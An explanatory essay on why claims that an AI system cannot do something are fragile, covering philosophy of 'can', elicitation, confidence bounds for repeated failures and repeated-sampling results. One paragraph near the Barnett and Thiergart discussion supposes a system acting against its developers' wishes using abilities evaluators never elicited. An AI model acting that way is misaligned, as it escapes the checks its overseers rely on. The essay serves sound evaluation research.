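# Why claims that an AI system cannot do something are more fragile than claims that it can

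## What does it mean to say that an AI system can or cannot do something?

A capability claim states what an AI system can or cannot do. Developers, regulators and researchers make such claims about most new systems, for example that one can pass a bar exam or that another cannot help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. One set of conditions under which a system succeeds is enough to show that it can do a task, but a claim that it cannot applies to every set of conditions within the claim's scope, including many that nobody has tried. How many that is depends on what "can" means, which everyday usage leaves rather open.

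Suppose a user asks a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) for the product of two twelve-digit numbers, in one plain question, and gets a wrong answer. Twenty more attempts with new numbers also fail. The user then connects the same network to a program that runs code. Now the model writes a line of code to multiply the numbers, the program runs it, and the model copies the result into its reply, which is right every time. An accountant who bought the whole system would say the model can multiply twelve-digit numbers, while a researcher who wants to know what arithmetic the network does unaided would say it can't. Another run wouldn't settle the disagreement, because they agree about the result of every run but differ over which parts of the setup may be changed.

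Those features have names. The *model* is the trained network alone. It consists of an architecture, the pattern of calculations that turns input into output, and weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. The *prompt* is the text given to the model. In the invented case the weights stayed the same, and the user added a *scaffold* (many engineers say *harness*), the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and decides when it stops. Language models read and write text in short chunks called tokens, and a *token budget* caps how many a system may read and write during a task. A budget too small for writing out long multiplication could cause a failure by itself. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes the weights, for instance on ten thousand worked multiplications.

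*Elicitation* is the effort, by any of these means, to bring out a system's best performance. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would produce. Nobody can calculate the gap from a test result alone, because nobody has yet obtained the second score.

### "Can" as possible given certain facts

The standard philosophical account of "can" goes back to two papers from the 1970s. One is Lewis's *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), in which a time traveler named Tim lies in wait in 1921 to shoot his grandfather, who in fact died in 1957. Lewis argues that Tim can kill his grandfather, given his fine rifle, long practice and easy target, and also that he cannot, given that his grandfather survived. On Lewis's account, both statements are true because to say that something can happen is to say that it is compossible (possible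 together) with certain facts, and the context of the conversation determines, sometimes not very well, which facts those are.

Lewis's more everyday example is speaking Finnish. An ape cannot do it, because its larynx and nervous system rule it out. Lewis could if we consider only his anatomy, but not if we also consider that he had no training in the language. Similarly, the multiplying model can multiply correctly if we consider only its weights, since it does so when it has the code tool. It may not be able to if we also specify that it has no tools.

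Lewis makes two further points in the same paper that apply to testing AI systems. Tim is bound to fail for some ordinary reason, perhaps a noise or a loss of nerve, but Lewis held that this does not prove Tim lacked the ability, because success can also take luck. He also warned against fatalists, who count facts about the outcome among the relevant facts and conclude that nobody can do anything except what they actually do. A tester can make the same mistake by concluding that a model cannot do something while holding fixed the exact prompt, every software setting and the random numbers used to pick each word. Only one output is possible under those conditions, so "the model cannot" means no more than "the model did not".

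Kratzer (1977), in *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean*, developed a related idea in the framework of possible worlds, which linguists use to model meaning. She argued that what must or can be true is relative to a body of premises. By her preliminary definitions, a statement *p* must be true relative to premises A if A entails *p*, and can be true if *p* is compatible with A, meaning that the two together involve no contradiction. Speakers usually leave the premises unspoken, though they can state them with the phrase "in view of". Menéndez-Benito (2007), in *Special Topics in Linguistics*, course notes on Kratzer's theory, gives the example of John, who must have been the murderer in view of the evidence, must go to jail in view of the law, and must sneeze in view of the state of his nose. Lewis called "can" equivocal, but Kratzer gives each word a single meaning with a gap that context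 fills.

On these definitions, "cannot *p*" is equivalent to "must not-*p*". Saying that a model cannot multiply twelve-digit numbers therefore means that the facts held fixed entail failure, which is a much stronger claim than that the model failed. The second part of Kratzer's paper deals with a further problem, which arises when premises contradict each other. Contradictory premises entail everything and are compatible with nothing, so relative to them "cannot" is true of every action. The same thing happens when the rules of a capability test conflict, for example when one rule requires the system to use a search engine and another forbids all tools. No run can satisfy both rules, so "the system cannot do it under these rules" is true regardless of the system's abilities.

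Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes Lewis's "compossible" to mean logically compatible and objects that the Finnish example then fails, because there is no contradiction in a man's speaking a language he never learnt. The objection looks right against Lewis's account as worded. An obvious repair is to count some general truths among the fixed facts, for instance that people do not speak languages they have never studied. The man's speaking Finnish is then logically incompatible with the fixed facts, but somebody must decide which generalisations are firm enough to include.

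An AI model's weights and architecture define a mathematical function, so its output for one input and one fixed way of choosing words can be calculated without relying on generalisations. Generalisations are needed to go from the inputs somebody has tried to all the others. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different prompts exactly one hundred tokens long, which is too many to test. The claim "No prompt will get this model to multiply" therefore rests on a generalisation about prompts, which may be wrong.

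### Ability, opportunity and the description of the task

Ordinary speech uses "can" in several senses without distinguishing them, and Kittle (2023) separates them in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*. J. L. Austin had observed that "he can" sometimes ascribes an ability without implying an opportunity, sometimes an opportunity without implying an ability, and sometimes both. Kittle's example is Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair while a child drowns in a nearby lake. Ben can swim in one sense, but in another he cannot save the child. A model is in a similar position when a filter blocks its dangerous answers before they reach the user. Whether the model can give those answers depends on whether the question is about the network or the product that the company sells.

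The missing code tool in the multiplication case is harder to classify. It could be compared to Ben's ropes, an outside obstacle to something the model could do anyway, or to a swimming lesson Ben never had. The ordinary meaning of "can" fits both comparisons, so it is better to list the conditions being held fixed.

The description of a task can also include conditions. Kittle, following the philosopher Ann Whittle, gives the example of Dina, who is able to drive a 16-seater minibus, or to drive it along narrow, icy roads, or to do that one-handed. Each longer phrase names a more demanding ability. Likewise, "multiply twelve-digit numbers without tools" is a different task from "multiply twelve-digit numbers", so two testers can appear to contradict each other when only one of them has included "without tools" in the task.

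### The orthodox analysis for models

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by Harding and Sharadin, applies this philosophical work to language models. They say an evaluator has to decide what counts as doing the task by choosing queries and a success condition. To test multiplication, for example, the queries could be particular pairs of numbers, and the success condition could be that the output matches the true product. A poor success condition alone can make a model wrongly appear unable to do the task. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Chen and colleagues on OpenAI's GPT-4, whose apparent decline on a coding task between updates came from a superficial change in how it formatted its code.

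Harding and Sharadin describe what they call the orthodox analysis of ability, which they take to be the one machine-learning practitioners work with. On this analysis, a model can do a given task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which it does the task reliably across the relevant queries. Background conditions are everything around the model during the test, from the wording of the prompt to the software settings.

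It helps to write the analysis with two quantities that their definition leaves implicit. Let *R* be the range of conditions a claim allows, let *s*(*B*) be the model's success rate under conditions *B*, and let *t* be the rate that counts as reliable. Then:

- the model can do the task if *s*(*B*) ≥ *t* for at least one *B* in *R*;
- the model cannot do the task if *s*(*B*) < *t* for every *B* in *R*.

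For the same *R* and *t*, each statement is the negation of the other. An *inability claim* is a statement of the second form.

Requiring reliability keeps the analysis from counting a lucky success as an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks each token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any answer a real language model might give, so if one success were enough, it would count as able to do almost anything. How high to set *t* is a separate decision. Harding and Sharadin note that for harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern.

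The phrase "there exists" reflects a distinction that cognitive scientists draw between competence, what a person or system has the capacity to do, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. Someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may still misjudge them in a badly lit room without having lost the skill. Harding and Sharadin list comparable changes in conditions that raise language models' scores: worked examples in the prompt, prompts that lead the model to write out intermediate steps, a different procedure for sampling its words, and, on a set of abstract puzzles called the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, a different way of splitting the text into tokens. The model's weights stay the same in each case, so the natural description is that the model already had the ability and the first test failed to bring it out.

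Harding and Sharadin reject the orthodox analysis because a model can succeed reliably by coincidence or memorisation. They propose instead that a model has an ability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Their objection applies to "can" claims that are too generous. For "cannot" claims, the orthodox analysis is still a demanding starting standard, because it requires failure throughout the range.

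### Where the model stops and its conditions begin

The line this assumes between the model and its background conditions is less obvious than it looks. The core of a language model is a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A tokenizer must first turn ordinary text into tokens, and an inference procedure must then turn the scores into probabilities and pick the next token, according to settings such as the *temperature*, which governs how random the choice is. Commercial products add input and output filters, hidden instructions before the user's first message, and links to outside programs, often with no sign to the user. Any text-based test therefore examines the model together with some of these layers, and even the "plain question" in the multiplication case passed through several of them.

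Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its core function, which is defined by its parameters (weights) and architecture. They treat the tokenizer, the inference procedure and all other scaffolding as background conditions. They regard this choice as largely a convention, and they test whether a convention is principled using what they call the fixed-point perspective. Under this test, a feature that stays the same across all evaluations of a model makes sense as part of the model, while a feature that evaluators vary belongs to the background. In practice, evaluators constantly vary prompts and sampling settings, so these are background conditions.

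Harding and Sharadin accept that when scaffolding becomes very complex, for instance when software chains many calls to a model together, it seems appropriate to treat the combination as a new model. Much current software wraps models this way, so if the test were applied strictly, the boundary of the model would move with every new product. It is simpler to use "model" for weights and architecture, to use "system" for a model together with its scaffold, and to name the scaffold whenever a claim depends on it. Fine-tuning raises a similar problem, because if weights identify a model, a fine-tuned network is strictly a different model. But people who ask whether a model could do something dangerous often want to know what someone could make it do with a little extra training, so for their purposes the weights are one more condition that may vary.

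### The range of conditions

The convention from here on is that the *range of conditions* contains all the ways of running the system that a claim allows, and that the range widens as the claim holds less fixed. The *held-fixed conditions* are the features that may not change. In the invented case, supposing that no rewording of the question would have helped, the ranges look like this:

| Held fixed | Free to vary | Does any permitted set-up multiply reliably? |
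|---|---|---|
| Prompt, tools, token budget, weights | Only the random choice of words | No |
| Tools, token budget, weights | Also the prompt | No |
| Weights | Also the tools and the token budget | Yes |
| The starting model and a limit on cost | Also the weights, through fine-tuning | Yes |

Each row permits every set-up in the row above and adds others, so a "yes" never becomes a "no" further down. Lewis uses "wider" in the opposite sense, for a delineation in which more facts are relevant and a person can therefore do less. His wider delineation corresponds to a narrower range of conditions here.

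Most disagreements about a "cannot" claim start when someone switches from one row of the table to another without saying so. For example, a tester runs one prompt many times, never gets a correct answer, and writes that the model cannot multiply large numbers. The claim is true in the top row's sense. But a reader who is deciding whether to rely on the inability will probably read it in the sense of the third or fourth row, and in this case that reading is false.

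## Why does allowing more conditions preserve "can" but threaten "cannot"?

In the multiplication example, the answer went from "no" to "yes" once the claim allowed tools, and nothing allowed after that changed it back. Allowing more conditions never changes a "yes" to a "no" for any task or system. This follows from the definitions of "can" and "cannot" alone.

As before, *R* is the range of conditions, *s*(*B*) is the success rate under one set-up *B*, and *t* is the required rate. Let *m*(*R*) be the highest success rate of any set-up in *R*. "Can" then means *m*(*R*) is at least *t*, and "cannot" means *m*(*R*) is below *t*. Let *R*′ be a wider range that includes every set-up in *R*.

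1. Some set-up in *R*, call it *B*₁, produces the highest rate in *R*, so *s*(*B*₁) = *m*(*R*).
2. *B*₁ also belongs to *R*′, because *R*′ leaves out nothing that was in *R*.
3. The highest rate in *R*′ is therefore at least *s*(*B*₁), which gives *m*(*R*′) ≥ *m*(*R*).

Widening the range from *R* to *R*′ can't lower the best success rate, because *R*′ includes every set-up in *R*. So if *m*(*R*) is at least *t*, *m*(*R*′) is too, and a true "can" stays true in any wider range. For the same reason, if *m*(*R*′) is below *t*, so is *m*(*R*), and a true "cannot" stays true in any narrower range. But a "cannot" for *R* may not hold for *R*′, because the system may reach *t* under one of the added set-ups, and a "can" for *R*′ may not hold for *R*, because it may depend on those set-ups.

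A range with no cap on the token budget contains infinitely many set-ups and may have no highest rate. For instance, the rates could keep rising towards 50% without any set-up reaching it. The conclusions still hold, because a "can" claim requires only one set-up that reaches *t*, and that set-up remains available when the range widens.

Widening the conditions permits extra set-ups without requiring them. Suppose a web browser distracts a model and cuts its success rate from 65% to 20%. With a pass mark of 50%, the model cannot do the task if the claim requires the browser, but it can if the browser is optional. Similarly, "up to 100,000 tokens" is a wider condition than "up to 10,000 tokens", but "exactly 100,000" is a different condition from "exactly 10,000", so a verdict for one exact length doesn't establish a verdict for the other.

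### Four set-ups and one pass mark

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can repair faulty computer programs, and they set the pass mark at a 50% success rate. Suppose also that the model succeeds 5% of the time when given a plain question, 30% when the prompt includes worked examples, 65% when it also has tools for running code, and 80% after fine-tuning on similar repairs. The evaluators start with the plain question and allow the other conditions one at a time.

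| Range of conditions | Best success rate in the range | Verdict at a 50% pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question only | 5% | Cannot |
| Plain question or worked examples | 30% | Cannot |
| Plain question, worked examples or tools | 65% | Can |
| Plain question, worked examples, tools or fine-tuning | 80% | Can |

The verdict changes from "cannot" to "can" when the evaluators allow tools. Fine-tuning then raises the best rate from 65% to 80%, and the verdict stays the same. If the fine-tuned model had instead reached only 10%, the best rate would have stayed at 65%, because the evaluators could still use the model from before fine-tuning.

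The order of the steps and the pass mark both affect when the verdict flips from "cannot" to "can". If the evaluators had allowed fine-tuning before tools, the verdict would have flipped at fine-tuning. With a pass mark of 25% it flips when worked examples are allowed, and with 70% it flips when fine-tuning is allowed. At 90% it never flips, so "cannot" is true of all four set-ups together. But whatever the order, and for any fixed pass mark, widening the range never changes "can" back to "cannot".

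### Untried set-ups inside the range

Evaluators rarely try every set-up that a claim allows, so the derivation also applies to testing, with the tried set-ups as a smaller range inside the claimed one. One success among them establishes "can" for the whole claimed range, but failure in all of them establishes "cannot" only for the set-ups tried. *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a 2026 paper on the limits of evaluation, describes it as well known that tests give only a lower bound on capability, and adds that a "cannot" claim is only as good as the effort put into asking.

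Suppose the evaluators try the plain question and the worked examples, then write that no prompt gets the model to 50%. A month later, somebody finds a prompt that gets it to 55%. The claim covered every prompt, including this one, so it was already false when they wrote it. If they had limited the claim to runs without tools, a later success with tools would not have contradicted it.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the model's best performance.

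They do allow one important exception in principle, because "cannot" carries over to narrower ranges. Suppose the worry is that outsiders will misuse a model. If the evaluators can get more out of the model than any outsider can, their failure implies that outsiders would fail too. Evaluators may have a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task, while outsiders have neither. The evaluators' range then contains the outsiders' range. But the evaluators must also use their wider access well enough to match the best result an outsider could get, and Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that evaluations at the time fell short of this.

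The exception also depends on security. If somebody steals or publishes the weights, outsiders can fine-tune the model too, and their range may be as wide as the evaluators'. Barnett and Thiergart see a harder problem with a system that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, since it might use abilities that no human evaluator brought out. In that case, the range is no longer limited to what human users can do with the model.

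### Popper on existential statements

Philosophers of science described the general pattern long before anyone tested language models. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) distinguished strictly existential statements, such as "there are black ravens", from strictly universal ones, such as "all ravens are black". Denying a statement of one kind always gives a statement of the other, so "not all ravens are black" means that there is a raven of another colour.

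Popper observed that a law of nature can be rewritten as a prohibition. The law of conservation of energy, for example, becomes "There is no perpetual motion machine". One working machine would refute this statement, but nobody can search all of space and time to verify it. Conversely, one white raven verifies "There are white ravens", and no number of black ones refutes it. Popper called both kinds of statement "unilaterally decidable", meaning observation can either verify or refute each one, but not both.

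"No prompt gets this model to repair programs" has the form of a prohibition, and "some prompt does" has the form of the statement about white ravens. The match isn't exact, because Popper reserved "strict" for statements without proper names, and a claim about one particular model usually contains a name. His argument still applies because the number of prompts is unlimited, so no tester can try them all.

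Popper also insisted that universal and existential statements are logically symmetrical. The asymmetry arises because observations concern single cases, and each run of an AI test likewise concerns one set-up. A proof that covered the whole range of set-ups at once would avoid the asymmetry. *What Lies Beyond Perception* makes an argument of this sort. A system that cannot tell two inputs apart has to treat them alike, so it cannot be right about both if they call for different answers. Rewording the instructions helps only if it enables the system to tell the inputs apart.

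Because an open-ended "can" claim is so easy to preserve, it may also be impossible to refute. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper gives the example of a claim that some sequence of Latin couplets, pronounced in the right way at the right time and place, makes the Devil appear. A successful summoning would verify the claim, but a failed one would show only that the verse or the moment was wrong. The claim that some prompt would get a model to design a working fusion reactor cannot be refuted either, as long as the speaker gives no hint of which prompt. The same is true of the objection that an untried prompt might overturn any "cannot" claim.

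Both "can" and "cannot" claims are better when they are more specific. Popper mentions hafnium, the element with atomic number 72, which chemists looked for in vain until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties. Chemists could do little to test the bare claim that such an element exists, but with the predictions they knew what to look for. Similarly, if someone claims that a model can repair programs when given 50 worked examples, a code tool and a stated budget, others can check the claim and may find it false.

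An inability claim can be tested completely when it covers few enough conditions to try each one. Popper contrasts a law about all harmonic oscillators (idealised vibrating systems) with the statement that nobody now living on Earth is taller than eight feet. The second covers a finite class, so given enough time somebody could measure everyone. Similarly, testers can run all twelve prompts to check the claim "None of these twelve prompts gets the model to 50% without tools." They still have to estimate each prompt's success rate from a limited number of attempts, so ordinary sampling error remains.

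A finite set of prompts can still be too large to test in full. There are roughly 10^470 prompts of one hundred tokens, and nobody will ever get through them all. Barnett and Thiergart's statement that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds is right about sets of that size but too strong for a list of twelve prompts, which can all be tested. However, we learn little from testing those twelve about what the system would do for a user who is free to write a thirteenth.

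### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation shows which way verdicts can change, but not how often they do. In another invented case, the four set-ups might score 5%, 6%, 6% and 7%, and "cannot" would hold at every step. Barnett and Thiergart make the stronger claim that a failed evaluation is not, on its own, strong evidence that a capability is absent. They may well be right, but that depends on how much scores usually rise with better elicitation, which only measurements can show.

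The result also depends on judging a system by its best set-up. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead counts a capability as present when a model's average performance, over a distribution of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. An average can fall when the range of conditions widens. If the four set-ups in the program-repair case have equal weight and the pass mark stays at 50%, the average over tools and fine-tuning is 72.5%, so the model "can". Adding worked examples lowers the average to about 58%, and adding the plain question lowers it to 45%, so the same model now "cannot". A claim that the system succeeds under *every* condition in the range is even more fragile, because one set-up in which it fails disproves the claim.

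An average suits a company that wants to know how a product will do for typical customers, whereas someone worried about a determined attacker needs the maximum. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) separates the two and treats finding the upper bound as a pressing goal in testing the most advanced systems. It argues that only averages require large samples. That is true if a single success answers the question, but if the pass mark is 50%, evaluators still have to repeat the successful set-up to learn whether it works at least half the time.

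The pass mark must stay the same as the range of conditions widens. Raising it from 50% to 70% turns the verdict for the range with tools from "can" into "cannot", but the new verdict is a different claim. Some researchers use two marks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's chance of success within a fixed computing budget. Tasks with a chance close to zero count as practically impossible, those above a higher threshold count as reliably solvable, and those in between count as neither. Under this scheme, "cannot" is no longer simply the negation of "can". If the lower mark were 1%, the model that repairs 5% of programs after a plain question would fall in the middle group, and an evaluator would have no grounds for writing "cannot". If each task is judged by the model's best set-up, widening the range can still only move it upwards, from impossible to the middle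 group to reliably solvable.

The task has to stay the same too. A range that allows every prompt includes prompts that contain the repaired program, and a model can score close to 100% by copying it out. That result meets the definition of "can" but is no evidence that the model can repair programs. Evaluators have to rule out such prompts, either by limiting the range or by defining the task as repairing a program without seeing the answer. Human help during a test creates a similar problem. *Open-World Evaluations* recommends human help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors) and test equipment failures. A helper who gets the model past a CAPTCHA leaves the whole repair to the model, but one who points to the faulty line does part of the task.

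Finally, the system has to be the same one. Companies sometimes replace the model behind a product but keep the product's name, and the new model may fail at something the old one did well. This doesn't contradict the derivation, because the set-up that used to succeed is no longer in the range. Keeping the model but withdrawing its code tool also removes set-ups from the range. A "can" from January therefore still holds in June, however many new prompts and tools have been added, provided that users can still run the set-up that worked in January.

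## How much does a failed test show?

A failed test is evidence that a system lacks an ability, and that evidence is stronger the more likely the test was to find the ability if the system had it. A well-known slogan about language models seems to imply that failures are no evidence at all: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling here means having the model generate text. The slogan comes from a tweet in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen was reminding users of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced in spring 2020. A forum member copied the tweet into the thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* on 18 July 2020. Gwern added that in the great majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, so he counted the failure as his own.

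Arram Sabeti, who was trying the model that same month, similarly wrote in his blog post *GPT-3* (2020) that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. To show how much wording matters, he ran four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story, five times each. Both men were writing while critics were sharing GPT-3's wrong answers as proof of what it lacked.

### An older version of the principle

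Gwern's sentence closely resembles one by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. At a NATO conference on software engineering in 1969, Dijkstra said, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." He explained why in a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*. A computer at his university worked with numbers 27 binary digits long, so it could perform 2^54 different multiplications. At 2^14 multiplications per second, trying each one once would take 2^40 seconds, or roughly 30,000 years. Trying only a sample was also hopelessly inadequate, he argued, because it would miss whole classes of critical cases.

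Dijkstra's argument applies to anything that testers treat as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. His remedy was to look inside and reason from the structure of the machine or program that if certain cases work, all the others must. He wanted programmers to write their programs so that this reasoning would be short. His remedy is much harder to apply to a language model, because training, not a programmer, sets its weights.

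Other speakers at the 1969 conference disagreed about how much a sample of tests can show. Hoare thought it easy to prove that testing by sampling is ultimately futile. Perlis thought that much of the complexity of programs is spurious and that properly studying a number of cases would be enough if testers could isolate the right ones. People who test AI systems have a similar problem, because a few well-chosen prompts may reveal more than thousands of careless ones.

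Although the two slogans have the same logical form, one wrong output is enough to refute the claim that a program is correct, but not to prove that an AI system lacks an ability. A wrong answer is what we would expect if the system lacked the ability, but it doesn't settle the question.

Dijkstra's slogan is too strong if taken literally. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he accepted exceptions. Testers can check every input of a function with finitely many inputs, just as they can try every prompt on a short list. With a language model, though, they have to try each prompt more than once.

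### Twenty failures in a row

A model attempts a task twenty times with the same prompt and tools, sampling its output afresh each time, and fails every time. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of twenty failures is (1 − *p*)^20. That is about one in a million if the model's success rate is 50%, and 36% if it is 5%. The result is therefore strong evidence against a 50% success rate but hardly any evidence against a 5% one.

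The usual upper limit on the success rate is the rate at which twenty failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. This is called a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. It means that twenty straight failures would be surprising if the true rate were 14% or more, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 14%. That probability would depend on what the evaluators knew beforehand.

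| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that a model with a 1% success rate fails every time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |

How many failures evaluators need depends on the success rate they want to rule out. Five straight failures are enough to reject a rate of 50% with 95% confidence. Rejecting a rate of 1% takes about 300, so twenty failures are weak evidence against it.

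The same calculation applies when a new operation has not yet caused a particular complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule from the statistician Hanley that if none of *n* patients had the complication, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, for *n* above 30. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With twenty attempts the rule gives 15%, slightly above the exact answer.

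Medical researchers have often taken such results to show no effect. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, complained that misreading "not significant" findings was a far greater problem than exaggerating significant ones. In *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, Altman and Bland (2004) criticised a trial whose investigators had concluded that removing the adenoids does not prevent further ear infections. The trial's 95% confidence interval included an 18% absolute reduction in risk. The investigators had been looking for a 25% reduction, so they had some grounds for saying the operation fell short of their target, but not for saying it had no effect.

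*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, distinguishes having no effect from having an effect too small to matter, and recommends confidence intervals and equivalence tests for showing the second. In an equivalence test, researchers decide how large an effect would have to be to matter, then check whether the data rule out effects that large. A claim that an AI system cannot reach a pass mark is similar, because it means that the system's true score is below the mark, though not necessarily zero. Evaluators can test such a claim by fixing the pass mark in advance and checking whether the upper bound of the confidence interval for the score falls below it.

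The 14% bound applies only to the conditions that produced the twenty failures. If the twenty attempts used different questions, drawn at random from a larger set, the bound applies to the average success rate over that set. A model that always solves a tenth of the questions and never solves the rest would have a 12% chance of failing on all twenty.

Repeating a failed test may also add no information. At a temperature of zero, a model picks its highest-scoring token at every step, so in principle it gives the same answer every time. A comment in an online discussion, *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, describes how GPT-3 could give the same wrong answer indefinitely at such a setting, even when another setting would give the right one almost 100% of the time.

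### What more attempts can do

A success rate of 1% is often enough if attempts can be repeated many times. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 63% for a 1% rate and 100 attempts. If something can pick out the correct attempt, a model given 100 attempts passes a 50% threshold that it would miss by a wide margin with one.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models, all now old, many independent attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1%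 with 10,000.

These gains depend on being able to recognise the right answer. Software tests can do this, but a programmer fixing a new bug may not have them. On a set of mathematics problems, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when the researchers chose one final answer by majority vote or with a second model that scores answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Some of the coverage may also be luck, since an attempt counted as correct if its final answer was right, regardless of how the model reached it.

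The same 1% success rate can therefore be dangerous in one use and useless in another. Someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked and can try again if it hasn't, but a patient who receives 100 different diagnoses, one of them correct, is no better off.

A test also needs a limit on the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues observe that with unlimited attempts, any model that gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero will eventually solve everything. This is true even of UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's program that picks tokens at random, so a "can" claim that allows unlimited attempts and a perfect checker is trivial. With a limit, failure can be quite informative. None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each, and Brown and colleagues speculate that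 the Pythia training data contained less code. After 10,000 failed attempts at a problem, the 95% upper bound on a model's success rate on it is about 0.03%, though only for the prompt that the researchers used.

Evaluators usually make far fewer attempts than the public does after a release. If a model succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, a team that tries 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no success, while users who together make 100,000 attempts should expect about ten successes. At the 1969 conference, Reynolds said that obscure bugs become more likely to appear with time and wider use.

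### Why some problems hold out

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, every extra attempt multiplies the chance of total failure by 1 − *p*, so that chance shrinks exponentially. The average success rate over a whole set of problems improves much more slowly. In the data of Brown and colleagues, the negative logarithm of the average success rate with *k* attempts follows a power law, roughly *ak*^−*b* for some constants *a* and *b*. When few problems remain unsolved, that quantity is close to the share of problems still unsolved. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show how both patterns can hold at once.

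In a hypothetical example, two sets of problems both have an average success rate of 50% on one attempt. In the first set, the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, so after nine attempts about one problem in 512 remains unsolved. In the second, the model's chances on different problems are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The unsolved share after *k* attempts is then 1/(*k* + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and still 1% after 99. The problems that remain unsolved are those on which the model had a tiny chance on each attempt.

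Schaeffer and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that the average failure rate after *k* attempts follows a power law with exponent *b* for large *k* if and only if the density of problems with success rate *p* behaves like *p*^(*b* − 1) as *p* approaches zero. They also found this pattern in Pythia models' results on 128 mathematics problems, where the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts while the average fell more slowly, following the power law.

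The problems a model has always failed are therefore likely to vary in difficulty. It may solve some once in ten thousand attempts, others once in a billion, and some never. After *N* failed attempts at each, an evaluator can't distinguish among success rates between zero and 1/*N*. Schaeffer and colleagues address this by fitting a smooth distribution of success rates to the results on all the problems, including the number with no successes. On simulated data with a known exponent, their estimates had about a tenth of the standard method's relative error. Such a fit can forecast how many of the unsolved problems the model will solve with more attempts, if the distribution keeps its assumed shape at success rates too low to have been measured. It can't predict whether the model will solve a particular problem.

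### How far a failure should move an estimate

Gwern's slogan is right about proof, at least when the range of prompts is open-ended. But failed tests can still make an ability less probable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

If 100 of 200 models have a certain ability, a model picked at random has it with probability 0.5. A weak test detects the ability in 30% of the models that have it and never passes a model that lacks it. It fails 70 models with the ability and 100 without, so a model that fails has the ability with probability 70/170, or about 0.41. A better test, which detects the ability 90% of the time, fails 10 models with the ability and 100 without, so the probability falls to about 0.09. Failing either test is evidence that a model lacks the ability. A failure would leave the probability at 0.5 only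 if the test had no chance of detecting the ability.

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in a 2009 paper on absence of evidence, defines the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose a model without an ability would always fail both a weak test and a better one. If a model with the ability would fail the weak test 70% of the time, failing that test favours inability by a factor of about 1.4. If it would fail the better test only 10% of the time, the factor for that test is 10.

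The chance that a test detects an ability is the chance that the set-up can bring out the ability at all, multiplied by the chance that the attempts then include a success. Suppose there is a one in three chance that the evaluators' prompt is suitable, and that with a suitable prompt the model succeeds in 10% of attempts. Twenty attempts with a suitable prompt would include a success 88% of the time, so the test would detect the ability about 29% of the time. Running the same prompt 1,000 times would raise that only to 33%. If the evaluators started with a probability of 0.5 that the model has the ability, failure would lower it to 0.41 after 20 attempts and to 0.40 after 1,000. They would learn much more by trying a different prompt.

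Three efforts, each with a 30% chance of detecting the ability, would all miss it 34% of the time if their misses were independent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Three failures would then lower the probability that the system has the ability from 0.5 to 0.26. But efforts often share a flaw. If the task needs a code tool and none of the three provides one, they all fail for the same reason, and the probability falls only to 0.41, the same as after one failure.

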